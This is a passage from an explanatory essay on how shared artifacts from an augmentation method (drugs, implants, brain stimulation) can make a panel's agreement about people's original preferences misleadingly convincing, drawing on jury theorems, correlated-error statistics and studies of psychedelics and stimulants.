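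| People on the panel | Independent, each right 68% of the time | 0.8 on 80% of questions, 0.2 on the rest | 0.92 on half of questions, 0.44 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 70% |
| 11 | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 56% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 50% |

With the second method, a panel of three does slightly better than one person, and every larger panel does worse than three. One person has a 44% chance of getting a hard question right, but the majority of a large panel has almost no chance. The second method doesn't satisfy Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence premise, because people have a 0.44 probability of being right on half of all questions, and there are no questions on which that probability is 0.56. Their example is more extreme, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.49, so one person is right 74% of the time but a huge group is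 right only half the time.

An investigator could know exactly how reliable people are and how correlated their judgments are, and still not know whether a bigger panel would help. That depends on how often the method leads most people to the wrong answer, which the investigator can't work out from those two figures.

Ladha's 1993 paper assumes only that voters are *interchangeable*, meaning that any two of them could swap places without affecting the probabilities, so it doesn't need to identify the common causes. This assumption is reasonable for twelve users of the same implant if the investigator knows nothing that distinguishes them. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, we can then treat the votes as if chance first picked one probability for the whole group, and each person was then independently right with that probability. For a panel, the probability would represent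 how easy the question is for people who use the method. Under further conditions on this probability, Ladha concluded that majorities do better than individuals, though except in extreme cases they don't approach certainty.

### Competence and independence are hard to have together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, objects that "one cannot have it both ways" when defending the premises of competence and independence, because one defence is about many questions and the other is about a single one. People count as competent because they are right about most questions. Their votes on a particular question count as independent if we hold fixed everything they share, including the evidence and the temperature of the room, so that nothing is left to correlate the votes.

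If we consider only the question about government by AI, put to people with this particular implant, their reports may well be independent. But to call them competent, we would have to know that the implant doesn't mislead people about this question. Dietrich thinks finding this out could be even harder than answering the question itself. If we consider a wide range of questions instead, it becomes more plausible that people are usually right, but some of those questions will mislead most of the panel at once.

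The revised theorem resolves this by requiring only that people do better than chance on enough problems. Dietrich argues that they generally will, because anyone who noticed they were wrong more often than right could start giving the opposite answer. This is reasonable for economists predicting recessions, who eventually find out whether they were right. The argument is much weaker for original preferences, because augmented people don't find out whether their reports were right. They could be wrong about most such questions for decades and have no reason to reverse their answers.

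A good record on other questions wouldn't settle the matter either. Dietrich notes that competence depends on the class of questions, and that one could make anybody look incompetent by picking only the questions they get wrong. He regards such a class as artificial, and says that people should do better than chance on a natural one. But questions about what people wanted before augmentation form a natural class, and the method has an obvious way of misleading its users about them, so implant users might be very good at mathematics and still do worse than chance on these questions.

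A majority can also reject a very specific claim that is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel that must say whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence may fit many nearby figures equally well, so most competent experts would say no. Likewise, people might originally have wanted government by AI only if judges stayed human and anyone could opt out. A yes-or-no vote on whether they had wanted exactly that could easily come out "no" even if they had.

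Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that when a large group chooses among several answers, the most popular one is almost certainly correct if each person is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. The correct answer might attract only 15% of the votes, provided that each wrong answer is expected to attract fewer. But the theorem still assumes that people's votes are independent given the truth, so its conclusion would not hold if they shared a method that made one wrong answer especially attractive.

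### If no fact settles what people wanted

All of these theorems assume that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. Some critics say that political choices have no correct answer, because they concern values or preferences rather than facts. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in *Jury Theorems* that this depends partly on the wording of the question. Asking British voters whether they preferred to stay in the European Union invites a preference, whereas asking whether membership was better for the country invites a judgement that could be mistaken.

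This objection is weaker for reports about original preferences. Ana may not be able to be right or wrong, in the relevant sense, about what she wants now, but whether she wanted to keep her job last March is a fact about the past. If she had a definite preference then, her report of it can be true or false, and a jury theorem can apply.

It is much less clear that there is a fact about what she *would* have wanted from a government she had never considered. Her answer might have depended on which arguments she heard first, or who she discussed them with. If equally sensible ways of thinking it over would have led her to different answers, there may be no correct one. In that case, it makes no sense to say that reports are right 80% of the time, and a unanimous panel would show only where this method tends to lead people.

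According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer can be a fact that a society constructs, as long as the society constructs it before the vote. By that standard, a view that Ana had worked out before her operation would count, but one she works out when investigators ask her a year later would not, because her report would be creating the preference it is supposed to describe.

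Investigators could remove some of the indeterminacy by asking a more precise question, such as what Ana would have concluded after a week of discussion with other unaugmented people. That question might well have a factual answer. But different procedures would give different answers, so the investigators would have to choose one. Panel members with different procedures in mind could agree without answering the same question.

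Another version of the theorem covers voters who each judge a different fact, such as which policy is in their own interest. A majority can then be a good guide to what is true of most voters, even though nobody was trying to work that out. For the twelve implant users, the question would be what most of them used to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, awkwardly for such theorems, the correct answer can change as the group grows. Recruiting a thirteenth and a fourteenth user would give investigators more reports, but about a different group of people.

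## Averaging reports that share an error

Jury theorems cover choices between fixed answers, but many preferences are a matter of degree. Investigators might want to know, for example, how strongly people weighed freedom against safety before augmentation existed. They could ask each member of a panel where the average person used to stand on a scale from 0 (only safety matters) to 100 (only freedom matters), and average the answers.

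Averages of many guesses can be surprisingly accurate. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton analysed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where people had guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were typically about 54 pounds out, but their average missed by less than a pound. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, explains results like this with an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

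squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread of the guesses

The spread is the variance of the guesses, or their mean squared distance from their own average. For Galton's contest, Page gives an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a spread of 2,955.4, which leaves a squared error of 0.6 for the averaged guess. Almost all of the individual error came from some people guessing too high and others too low, so averaging removed almost all of it.

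To derive the identity, we write each person's error as the difference between their guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across everyone because people's differences from the average guess add up to zero. As *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes, the identity doesn't require the guesses to be independent.

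Suppose the average person's true position on freedom and safety was 60, and three panel members put it at 54, 60 and 66. Their mean squared error and their spread are both 24, so the squared error of their average is 24 − 24 = 0. Now suppose the augmentation method adds ten points to everyone's answer, so they report 64, 70 and 76. The spread is still 24, but the mean squared error is 124, so the squared error of the average is 124 − 24 = 100, and the average is off by the full ten points.

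If panel members agree closely, the spread is close to zero, so by the identity their average is about as wrong as a typical member. Averaging then barely reduces the error, whether the members are already accurate or share an error.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, object that nobody can increase the spread of guesses while holding individual error fixed, since more scattered guesses tend to be further from the truth. They checked this against economists' forecasts of US economic output and found that the average was usually less accurate when the forecasters disagreed more. So investigators shouldn't pick panel members just to make the answers more varied, because some of the variety would be extra error.

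The usual explanation for accurate averages is that people's errors scatter evenly around the truth. Reia and Fontanari point out that this is a strong assumption, because it implies that people in some sense know the right answer. It is also easy to push everybody's guesses in one direction. If an experimenter mentions the number 400 in passing to one group and 800 to another before both guess how many sweets are in the same jar, their averages differ greatly.

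### Truth, artifact and individual error

We can write each panel member's report as a sum:

report = truth + shared artifact + individual error

The artifact is the same for everyone who uses the method. Investigators don't know its size or direction, so they treat it as a random quantity that is zero on average, with standard deviation *a*. (The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and its square is the variance.) If they knew that the method usually added six points, they could subtract six from every report, and *a* would describe their remaining uncertainty. Individual errors have standard deviation *b* and are unrelated to each other and to the artifact.

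Each report then has an error variance of *a*² + *b*². Two people's errors have only the artifact in common, so the correlation between them is

ρ = *a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

When investigators average *n* reports, the individual errors partly cancel and their contribution to the variance falls to *b*²/*n*. The artifact doesn't cancel at all, so the average has an error variance of *a*² + *b*²/*n*. If people were equally accurate but had unrelated errors, the average of *m* of them would have a variance of (*a*² + *b*²)/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of judges*, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the correlated panel's:

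*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

Survey statisticians use the same formula for clustered samples, and call 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ the design effect. Interviewing twenty people in one village reveals less about a country than interviewing one person in each of twenty villages, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied the idea to expert judgement in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the loss of precision can be "remarkably large", and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

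*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the formula for votes. With a correlation of 0.1, the share of votes for an answer is no more stable in a committee of a thousand than it would be among about ten independent voters. The jury theorems allow a large majority to be right despite a small shared error, but even a small shared error shifts an average. If the artifact adds two points to everyone's report, it adds two points to the average.

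### Twenty people who are worth four

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shared error has a standard deviation of 6 points and individual errors have a standard deviation of 12. The correlation between any two people's reports is then 36 ÷ (36 + 144) = 0.2. Averaging twenty reports is therefore only as precise as averaging 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4.2, independent ones, and no panel of any size can match more than five.

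The *standard error* is the typical error of the average. For twenty people it is √(36 + 144/20), or about 6.6 points. But investigators would normally estimate it from how much the reports vary, which the artifact doesn't affect. They would see a standard deviation of about 12, divide it by √20, and get 2.7.

The last column of the table shows what happens if they use this figure to calculate a 95% interval, a range that is supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time. The column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

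| People on the panel | Effective number of judges | Real standard error | Standard error from the visible spread | How often the "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 81% |
| 12 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 10% |

Larger panels are slightly more accurate, but the investigators' confidence grows much faster than the accuracy. With a thousand people, they would report an interval less than two points wide, and it usually wouldn't contain the true value.

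Economic forecasts show how badly a shared error can affect an average. Reia and Fontanari examined 8,650 sets of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. In 85% of them, the true value lay outside the 95% interval implied by the forecasts' spread. The average beat most of the individual forecasters in 67% of the real sets, compared with 99.8% of simulated sets whose forecasts were just as spread out but centred on the truth.

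Some of the real forecasters' shared error presumably came from events that nobody foresaw, which would make them all wrong in the same direction. An augmented panel describes the past, so it wouldn't have that problem, and we shouldn't apply the 85% to it. Shared error also depends on the task. Reia and Fontanari found no clear sign of it when ordinary people estimated the length of a paper strip, but they did when people estimated the number of sweets in a jar. Reporting humanity's former view of freedom is probably more like estimating the sweets.

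In the worked example, reducing uncertainty about the artifact helps more than recruiting more people. Lowering the artifact's standard deviation from 6 to 5 would reduce the standard error for twenty people from 6.6 to 5.7. If the artifact's standard deviation stayed at 6, even an infinitely large panel would only reduce the standard error to 6. One way to shrink the shared error is to use several methods with unrelated artifacts.

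An augmentation method that reduced people's individual errors but not the artifact would make the panel look much more accurate than it is. Suppose individual errors fell from 12 points to 4. The twenty reports would agree closely, and the standard error calculated from their spread would drop to 0.9, but the real standard error would drop only from 6.6 to 6.1. The correlation between reports would rise to 0.69, so the panel would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent people, each as accurate as the improved panel members. This effective number would fall even though the average improved a little, because it measures how much is gained by asking more people rather than how accurate they are.

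### What the panel's own answers cannot reveal

The main difficulty is that investigators can't work out the size of the artifact from the reports, just as the buyer of the thermometers couldn't detect the calibration error from their agreement. Subtracting one person's report from another's cancels both the true value and the shared artifact, so differences between panel members' reports reflect only individual errors, however large the panel is.

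Investigators also need ρ to calculate the effective number of judges, but they can't calculate ρ from one panel's answers to one question, because the artifact takes only one value there. If they asked the panel many questions, both the artifact and the true answers would vary, and investigators couldn't separate the two without some *calibration questions*, whose answers they know and the panel doesn't. Even then, they would have to assume that the method distorts the panel's answers to these questions about as much as its answers to questions nobody can check.

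Without such questions, somebody has to estimate the correlation by judgement. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested ways of doing this and found that direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates derived in other ways, and that training and experience with the variables helped somewhat. Investigators of a new augmentation method wouldn't have that experience, because they would never have seen its users' answers compared with the truth.

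This assumes the method shifts everyone equally. If people on a higher dose of a drug reported a greater love of freedom than people on a lower dose, part of the artifact would show up as a trend with dose. Investigators who didn't record the doses would probably mistake this variation for individual error.

If panel members report their own former positions instead of the average person's, their answers differ partly because they really used to want different things. The spread of their answers then no longer measures error, and the panel's average still contains the full artifact.

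### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measurement *reliable* if it gives repeatable answers and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Their sense of "reliable" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a reliable witness is usually right. The five thermometers were reliable in the psychologists' sense, even though they all read about two degrees too high.

Agreement between panel members is evidence of reliability, and so is getting the same answers from them a month later. Neither is much evidence of validity if the artifact is as stable as a memory would be. Poor reliability does count against validity, so a divided panel is evidence against a method that is supposed to be accurate.

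An artifact can even raise standard measures of agreement. Suppose the true answers to many questions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the artifact takes a new value for each question. Without the artifact, the correlation between two people's answers would be 225 ÷ (225 + 144), or 0.61. With it, the correlation is (225 + 36) ÷ (225 + 36 + 144), or 0.64, because the artifact moves both people's answers together. For averages of twenty people, 97% of the variation between questions would count as real in a conventional reliability calculation, but only 84% comes from differences in the true answers. Most of the rest comes from the artifact.

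Correlated sources tend to give consistent answers, and people take this consistency as a sign of accuracy. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the resulting mistake an "illusion of validity".

### Whether people discount correlated sources

Investigators who understood this could widen their intervals accordingly, but experiments suggest that many people wouldn't, even when told exactly how their sources are related.

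Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants in Bonn, mostly students, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could calculate the other three estimates from the first estimate and the averages.

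In one task, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Simply averaging these numbers gives 9.88, which is too high because it counts the first computer's high estimate several times. In nine of the ten tasks, the second group's answers differed from the first group's in the direction this mistake would produce. The mistake cost the second group almost half of what they could expect to earn for accuracy.

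Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting the double counting, to 1, for ignoring it. According to their appendix, the median score was 0.68 in the group with correlated sources and 0.05 in the other group. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the double counting.

The participants could generally do the arithmetic. Their neglect of the correlation disappeared when there were only two computers and one average to interpret, and it came back when the researchers added more messages without making the arithmetic harder. The neglect also fell substantially when participants alternated between the correlated and uncorrelated versions, which drew attention to the difference. People with better grades and test scores neglected the correlation less, so augmented people might be good at spotting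 it in others. But that wouldn't help unaugmented investigators, who have to decide how much to trust the augmented people.

The investigators' problem is also harder than the participants'. Participants in Bonn could recover the independent estimates exactly, but investigators dealing with an artifact have no such estimates to recover. They should therefore be less confident, even though they have no better number to offer.

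Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people give too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones. So people may sometimes give agreement too little weight, though this is less of a worry if the method has a large effect on everyone's answers.

The Bonn experiments used numbers from computers, while *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 American adults, on agreement between written sources. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the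 same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

Four articles with four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and four articles with one expert raised it by 13. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Most participants could remember which experts they had read about, so they hadn't missed the repetition. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the articles with student essays, and when participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating.

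In the fourth experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Even among them, the groups with separate and repeated sources didn't differ significantly. But the gap between these participants was six points, and each group had only about forty of them, so they may have discounted the repeated source a little.

Counting a repeated source more than once can be reasonable. If four journalists choose the same expert, they may have checked that the expert is good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make this less plausible, but acknowledge that students might also have picked the most persuasive source. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports that Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, later retested the illusion of consensus and found a way to help people avoid it.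 Still, agreement itself seems to sway people consistently. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims on a mock social media site, and almost all of them moved their beliefs towards the consensus.

People did much better in the last experiment by Yousif and colleagues, which was about whether a bear had been on a school campus. Four articles citing four different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, but four articles citing the same witness raised it by only 4. One person's sighting plainly doesn't become more certain when four articles repeat it. Twelve implant users would seem more like the four separate witnesses, because each would be consulting their own memory. People who are good at noticing a repeated witness might therefore still miss the correlation between the implant users' reports.

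## Shared effects of a method: evidence from drugs, implants and software

The shared artifacts in the earlier examples were imaginary, but researchers have measured how several real drugs and devices affect beliefs, confidence and performance. None of these methods makes anyone much smarter, and hardly any of the studies asked people what they used to want. The studies still give some idea of how often a single method moves many people in the same direction, and how far.

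A method could lead its users to agree on something false in at least three ways. It could affect the *content* of their beliefs by making one particular belief more attractive to everybody. It could raise their *confidence* in whatever comes to mind. Or it could raise their *openness to suggestion*, so that they absorb the views of those around them. An implant that made people trust machines would affect content. An implant that made every passing thought feel like a discovery, or made its users pick up the opinions of the clinic's staff, would not favour any particular answer, but its users might still end up with the same one.

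### Metaphysical beliefs after psychedelics

Many people who take psychedelics, such as LSD, DMT and psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms), feel afterwards that they have learned something about reality. Researchers can question the same people before and after they take the drug, which makes psychedelics one of the better tests of whether a method itself influences what its users believe.

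*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who planned to attend a ceremony or other guided session with a psychedelic. Nine questions measured how far they rejected physicalism, the view that reality is entirely physical and the brain explains the mind. One question was whether there is another realm beyond the physical world that people can visit. On average, the 122 people in the main analysis had moved away from physicalism, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.33 four weeks after the session and 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, the figures were 0.53 and 0.73.

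Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.46 means that about 68% of people moved away from physicalism and 32% moved towards it, compared with an even split if the average change were zero. This effect is much weaker than the one in the worked example of a unanimous panel, where the artifact made everyone give the same answer.

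Even a small shared effect can matter when investigators average people's reports. Suppose the shift a new method causes in all its users is typically *d* times as large as the variation between individuals. The formula for the effective number of judges then limits any panel, however large, to the equivalent of at most 1 + 1/*d*² independent people.

| Effect size (*d*) | People who move in the common direction | Most independent judges a panel can equal |
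|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (all, four weeks) | 63% | 10.2 |
| 0.46 (all, six months) | 68% | 5.7 |
| 0.73 (first-time users, six months) | 77% | 2.9 |

The last column is only a rough guide. It applies when the shift is unknown, since investigators who had measured the shift could subtract it. It also assumes that a method shifts people's reports about their former views as much as it shifts their present views, which nobody has tested. But it suggests that a method with only a modest effect on each member could make most of a large panel redundant.

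The survey had no control group, so the drug may not have caused the whole shift. Timmermann and colleagues also asked five of its questions in a depression trial. Thirty patients received two full doses of psilocybin, and 29 received two tiny doses and daily escitalopram, a common antidepressant. After six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism (*d* = 0.45), while the escitalopram group's smaller shift (*d* = 0.2) was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.041), and the more usual two-sided test would have given about 0.08. Patients could probably tell which treatment they had received, so their expectations may have contributed.

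Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, found much less change in metaphysical views. They used adverts that didn't mention beliefs to recruit people who were about to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. Among the 623 people who answered every time, agreement with materialism, dualism and idealism hardly moved over two to three months, and agreement with determinism rose slightly. Atheists made up 24% of a slightly larger group beforehand and 25% afterwards.

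The same study did find a change in what people consider conscious. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement that some insects can have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement about plants rose from 0.64 to 0.95. Only 255 people answered these questions every time. This study had no control group either. Of the 7,989 people who gave their religious position at the start, only 657 gave it again at the end.

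The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in the first survey planned to attend a ceremony or guided session, while 2–4% of those in the second were in a ceremony. The first survey also had a larger share of people taking a psychedelic for the first time. In an exploratory analysis of first-time users by Nayak and colleagues, agreement with materialism did fall, by 0.27 standard deviations. Psychedelics may therefore shift metaphysical beliefs modestly, and most strongly in first-time users, or the ceremonies may cause part of the change.

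Both studies measured beliefs rather than preferences. Still, psilocybin users could become more inclined to think that insects are conscious without becoming more or less religious, so a method can apparently change one belief but not a closely related one.

### What people remember believing

An earlier survey by Nayak's group comes closer to testing reports about original preferences, because it asked people to recall what they had believed before a psychedelic experience. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes*, 29% said they had been "believers" in something like God or a higher power before the experience, and 59% said they were believers afterwards. The share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%. In the later study, which first recorded people's beliefs before they took the drug, neither share changed by more than about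 one percentage point.

People in the earlier survey answered an average of eight years after the experience, and they may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been. Nayak and colleagues found a further sign of this in the questions about consciousness. People in the earlier survey recalled lower ratings from before the drug than people in the later study gave before taking it, but the two groups' ratings for afterwards were similar.

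There are other explanations. The earlier survey was advertised as being about belief change, so it probably attracted people whose beliefs had changed. Most people in the later study had taken psychedelics before, so their "before" answers may already have reflected earlier trips. But the later study found no shift towards belief among the 172 respondents who had never taken a psychedelic, so previous use is a weaker explanation for the religious results. Because different people took the two surveys, the results can't show that any particular person misremembered.

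If faulty memory explains part of the gap, many people made the same mistake about their former selves. It would be the opposite of the mistake implant users might make, which is to take a new view for one they had always held. A drug could lead people to misremember their old views without damaging their memory, because those who believe that psychedelics open minds could infer that their own had been closed. Asking more of them would have seemed to confirm that the drug had opened their minds, and the doubt arose only from answers given before they took it.

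*Navigating groundlessness* describes a survey of DMT users in which half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. That survey was also retrospective, so the same caution applies.

### Entities and spirals

People who take DMT often report meeting an entity. *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* covers 3,778 accounts that users posted to a Reddit forum between 2009 and 2018, and 45.5% of them mention such an encounter. *Computational spirits* cites a study in which researchers interviewed users after recreational sessions and heard of an encounter in 34 out of 36 cases. Some of the difference may arise because interviewers can ask about encounters, while people who post online choose what to mention.

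Forum users also read each other's posts, so their accounts aren't independent. But the drug itself probably contributes to their agreement. In *Psychological and physiological effects of extended DMT*, volunteers received slow infusions of DMT or a placebo, and at two of the doses their ratings for entity encounters rose in the later part of the infusion.

There is much less agreement about who the entities are. In the Reddit encounters, 24% of the entities were feminine figures, 17% were deities, 16% were aliens and 6.5% were jesters. DMT seems to make people more likely to feel that somebody was there, while their own minds or their culture supply the details. Whether or not altered states reveal something real, apparent agreement depends heavily on the question asked. A panel of DMT users might almost all agree that they had met someone, but describe very different beings. Investigators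 who asked only whether they had met someone would miss this disagreement.

Geometric patterns are a clearer case of people reporting the same thing without an external object to cause it. About a third of the Reddit accounts mention fractals, shapes or patterns. In the 1920s, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver studied the visions that mescaline causes, and later sorted the recurring patterns into four families: lattices, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals.

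The layout of the visual system can explain several of these patterns. Each point a person sees corresponds to a point in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process images. A point at distance *r* from the centre of gaze, in direction θ, has a position in the cortex of roughly (log *r*, θ). In 1979, Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed that a drug can make activity in this area unstable, so that it settles into regular stripes. The person then sees whatever image would normally produce those stripes. Stripes along which log *r* is constant look like circles around the centre of gaze, or a tunnel. Stripes along which θ is constant look like rays, and slanted stripes look like spirals.

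Like Lewis's witnesses, people who separately describe the same spiral are unlikely to have agreed by chance, but their visual systems are wired alike. Their agreement is good evidence about that wiring but no evidence of a spiral in the room. Detailed agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared artifact, because an artifact can be detailed too.

### False ideas that feel like insights

A method could also mislead people without favouring any particular belief, by making ideas feel true. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether a feeling of insight from one source can make an unrelated claim seem more true. In a preregistered experiment, 300 participants rated how true statements were while solving anagrams. They gave higher ratings to statements that came with an anagram they had solved, even when the statement was false. The effect was stronger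 when solving the anagram gave them an "Aha!" moment, with an effect size of 0.63.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* extended this in two larger experiments to beliefs that are harder to check, such as the belief that people's core qualities are fixed. In the first, with 3,000 participants, such statements seemed truer to people who solved an anagram and felt an Aha! moment. The second, with 1,564 participants, showed that the effect occurred only when the feeling coincided with the statement. None of these experiments involved a drug, and they measured how true a statement seemed rather than what people wanted.

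Feelings of insight are normally informative, since many studies have found that people report them more often for correct solutions than for wrong ones. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* notes that the size of this difference depends on the task, and that people also report them for wrong solutions. A method could make the feeling much less informative by producing it too easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that people normally have the feeling for 80% of their correct answers and 20% of their wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a method raised these figures to 95% and 90%, the ratio would fall to about 1.06 and the feeling would be almost worthless as evidence, though the person having it might not notice any difference.

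Higher confidence alone wouldn't make people agree, since twelve people could each become certain of something different. But if the same idea occurs to all of them first, higher confidence could stop them from looking any further. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* shows how an experimenter can prompt the same idea in many people. Participants first saw words on a theme, then solved anagrams that resembled another word on the theme but had a different solution. These look-alike anagrams produced most of the false Aha! moments. The false insights were also associated with false memories of the words the anagrams resembled. But the false insights felt weaker than true ones, so participants may have had some ability to tell them apart.

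People on psychedelics have insights about their own past, too. *The Relationship Between Psychedelic Use and Positive Adult Development in Emerging Adulthood*, a review, cites McGovern and colleagues' concern that an insight can seem profound during the experience and later turn out to be false. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who comes to believe, while on the drug, that her dead mother burned her with a cigarette when she was an infant. The belief feels true to her, but nobody still alive can confirm it.

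*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, which sets out a theory of how psychedelics relax people's beliefs, mentions a patient in a psilocybin trial who seemed to recover a repressed memory. It suggests treating such experiences as "psychologically real", meaning that they fill a gap in the person's understanding of themselves. This may be sensible in therapy, where the aim is to help the patient get better, but it doesn't help investigators who need to know whether the event happened, or whether someone really had the preference they now remember.

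Psychedelics don't always make memory worse. In *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory*, experienced users of ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT, recollected more of what they studied while on the drug, without an increase in confident false memories. But the study was observational, and it tested memories formed after taking ayahuasca, whereas people's original preferences date from before they used the method.

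### Openness to suggestion

Therapists who worked with LSD in the 1950s and 1960s noticed that it made people more suggestible. In a modern test summarised by the Beckley Foundation (2018), which helps to run a psychedelics research programme, ten people received LSD on one day and saline on another. They experienced suggested effects, such as an outstretched arm growing heavier, more vividly on LSD. A simpler test of mental imagery showed no reliable difference. *LSD, madness and healing* (Wießner, Falchi and colleagues, 2021) reports a later double-blind experiment in which 24 volunteers received LSD or a placebo, and LSD again increased suggestibility.

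*Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* describes an experiment more relevant to how people form opinions than imagining a heavy arm. People on LSD adjusted their opinions more towards those of a group, but only when the group's opinions were already fairly close to their own. If augmentation had a similar effect, it might turn near-agreement on a panel into full agreement without persuading anyone who strongly disagreed.

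Suggestion may also explain some of the shift that Timmermann and colleagues found. Participants who felt more emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony moved further from physicalism, and the strength of this relationship depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. These are correlations, so they don't show that the group caused the shift. The researchers acknowledge that they should have measured the beliefs of the people around the participants, including the depression trial's staff, who might have passed on their own views.

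Later analyses of the trial suggest that being suggestible is different from expecting a treatment to work. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that more suggestible patients improved more on psilocybin, but not on escitalopram. Patients' expectations of psilocybin didn't predict how much it helped them. Telling panel members to expect nothing in particular from an augmentation method might therefore do little to stop their surroundings from influencing them.

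If a drug mainly makes people open to suggestion, users who share a setting should agree with each other, and users in different settings should disagree. Some evidence supports this. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* follows a man called Adrien through rituals at Takiwasi, a centre in Peru, where the people he regarded as authorities gradually shaped what he saw and how he interpreted it. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* argues that psychedelics can strengthen very different political views, depending on who takes them and where. Both rely on case studies, which can show that the setting sometimes matters but not how much it matters on average.

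Software can supply the suggestions itself. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. The researchers chose which side the assistant favoured, and could have reversed the push by changing its instructions. The experiment measured opinions soon after the task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

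### Stimulants and brain stimulation

Few people take psychedelics to reason better. Stimulants are closer to augmentation in purpose, but studies of them mostly measure performance. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, then asked them to solve knapsack problems, in which they chose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. People on the drugs spent longer and tried more steps, but their solutions were worth less. Their chance of finding the best solution, about 50%, didn't fall significantly.

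The drugs also made people's strategies more random, and those who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. That would be a problem for a programme that picked its most able candidates and gave them stimulants, but random mistakes threaten a panel less than shared ones do.

Stimulants may also affect confidence. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes a study of ten pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours and rated themselves more confident after taking modafinil. Their added confidence may have been justified, since the drug also made them feel more alert. We can't conclude much about healthy, rested people from such a small study under such unusual conditions.

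Weak electrical stimulation through the skull can improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect. If everyone on a panel received stimulation in the same place, they might all have the same weakness. But this finding, too, is about performance and doesn't show that stimulation changes what people value.

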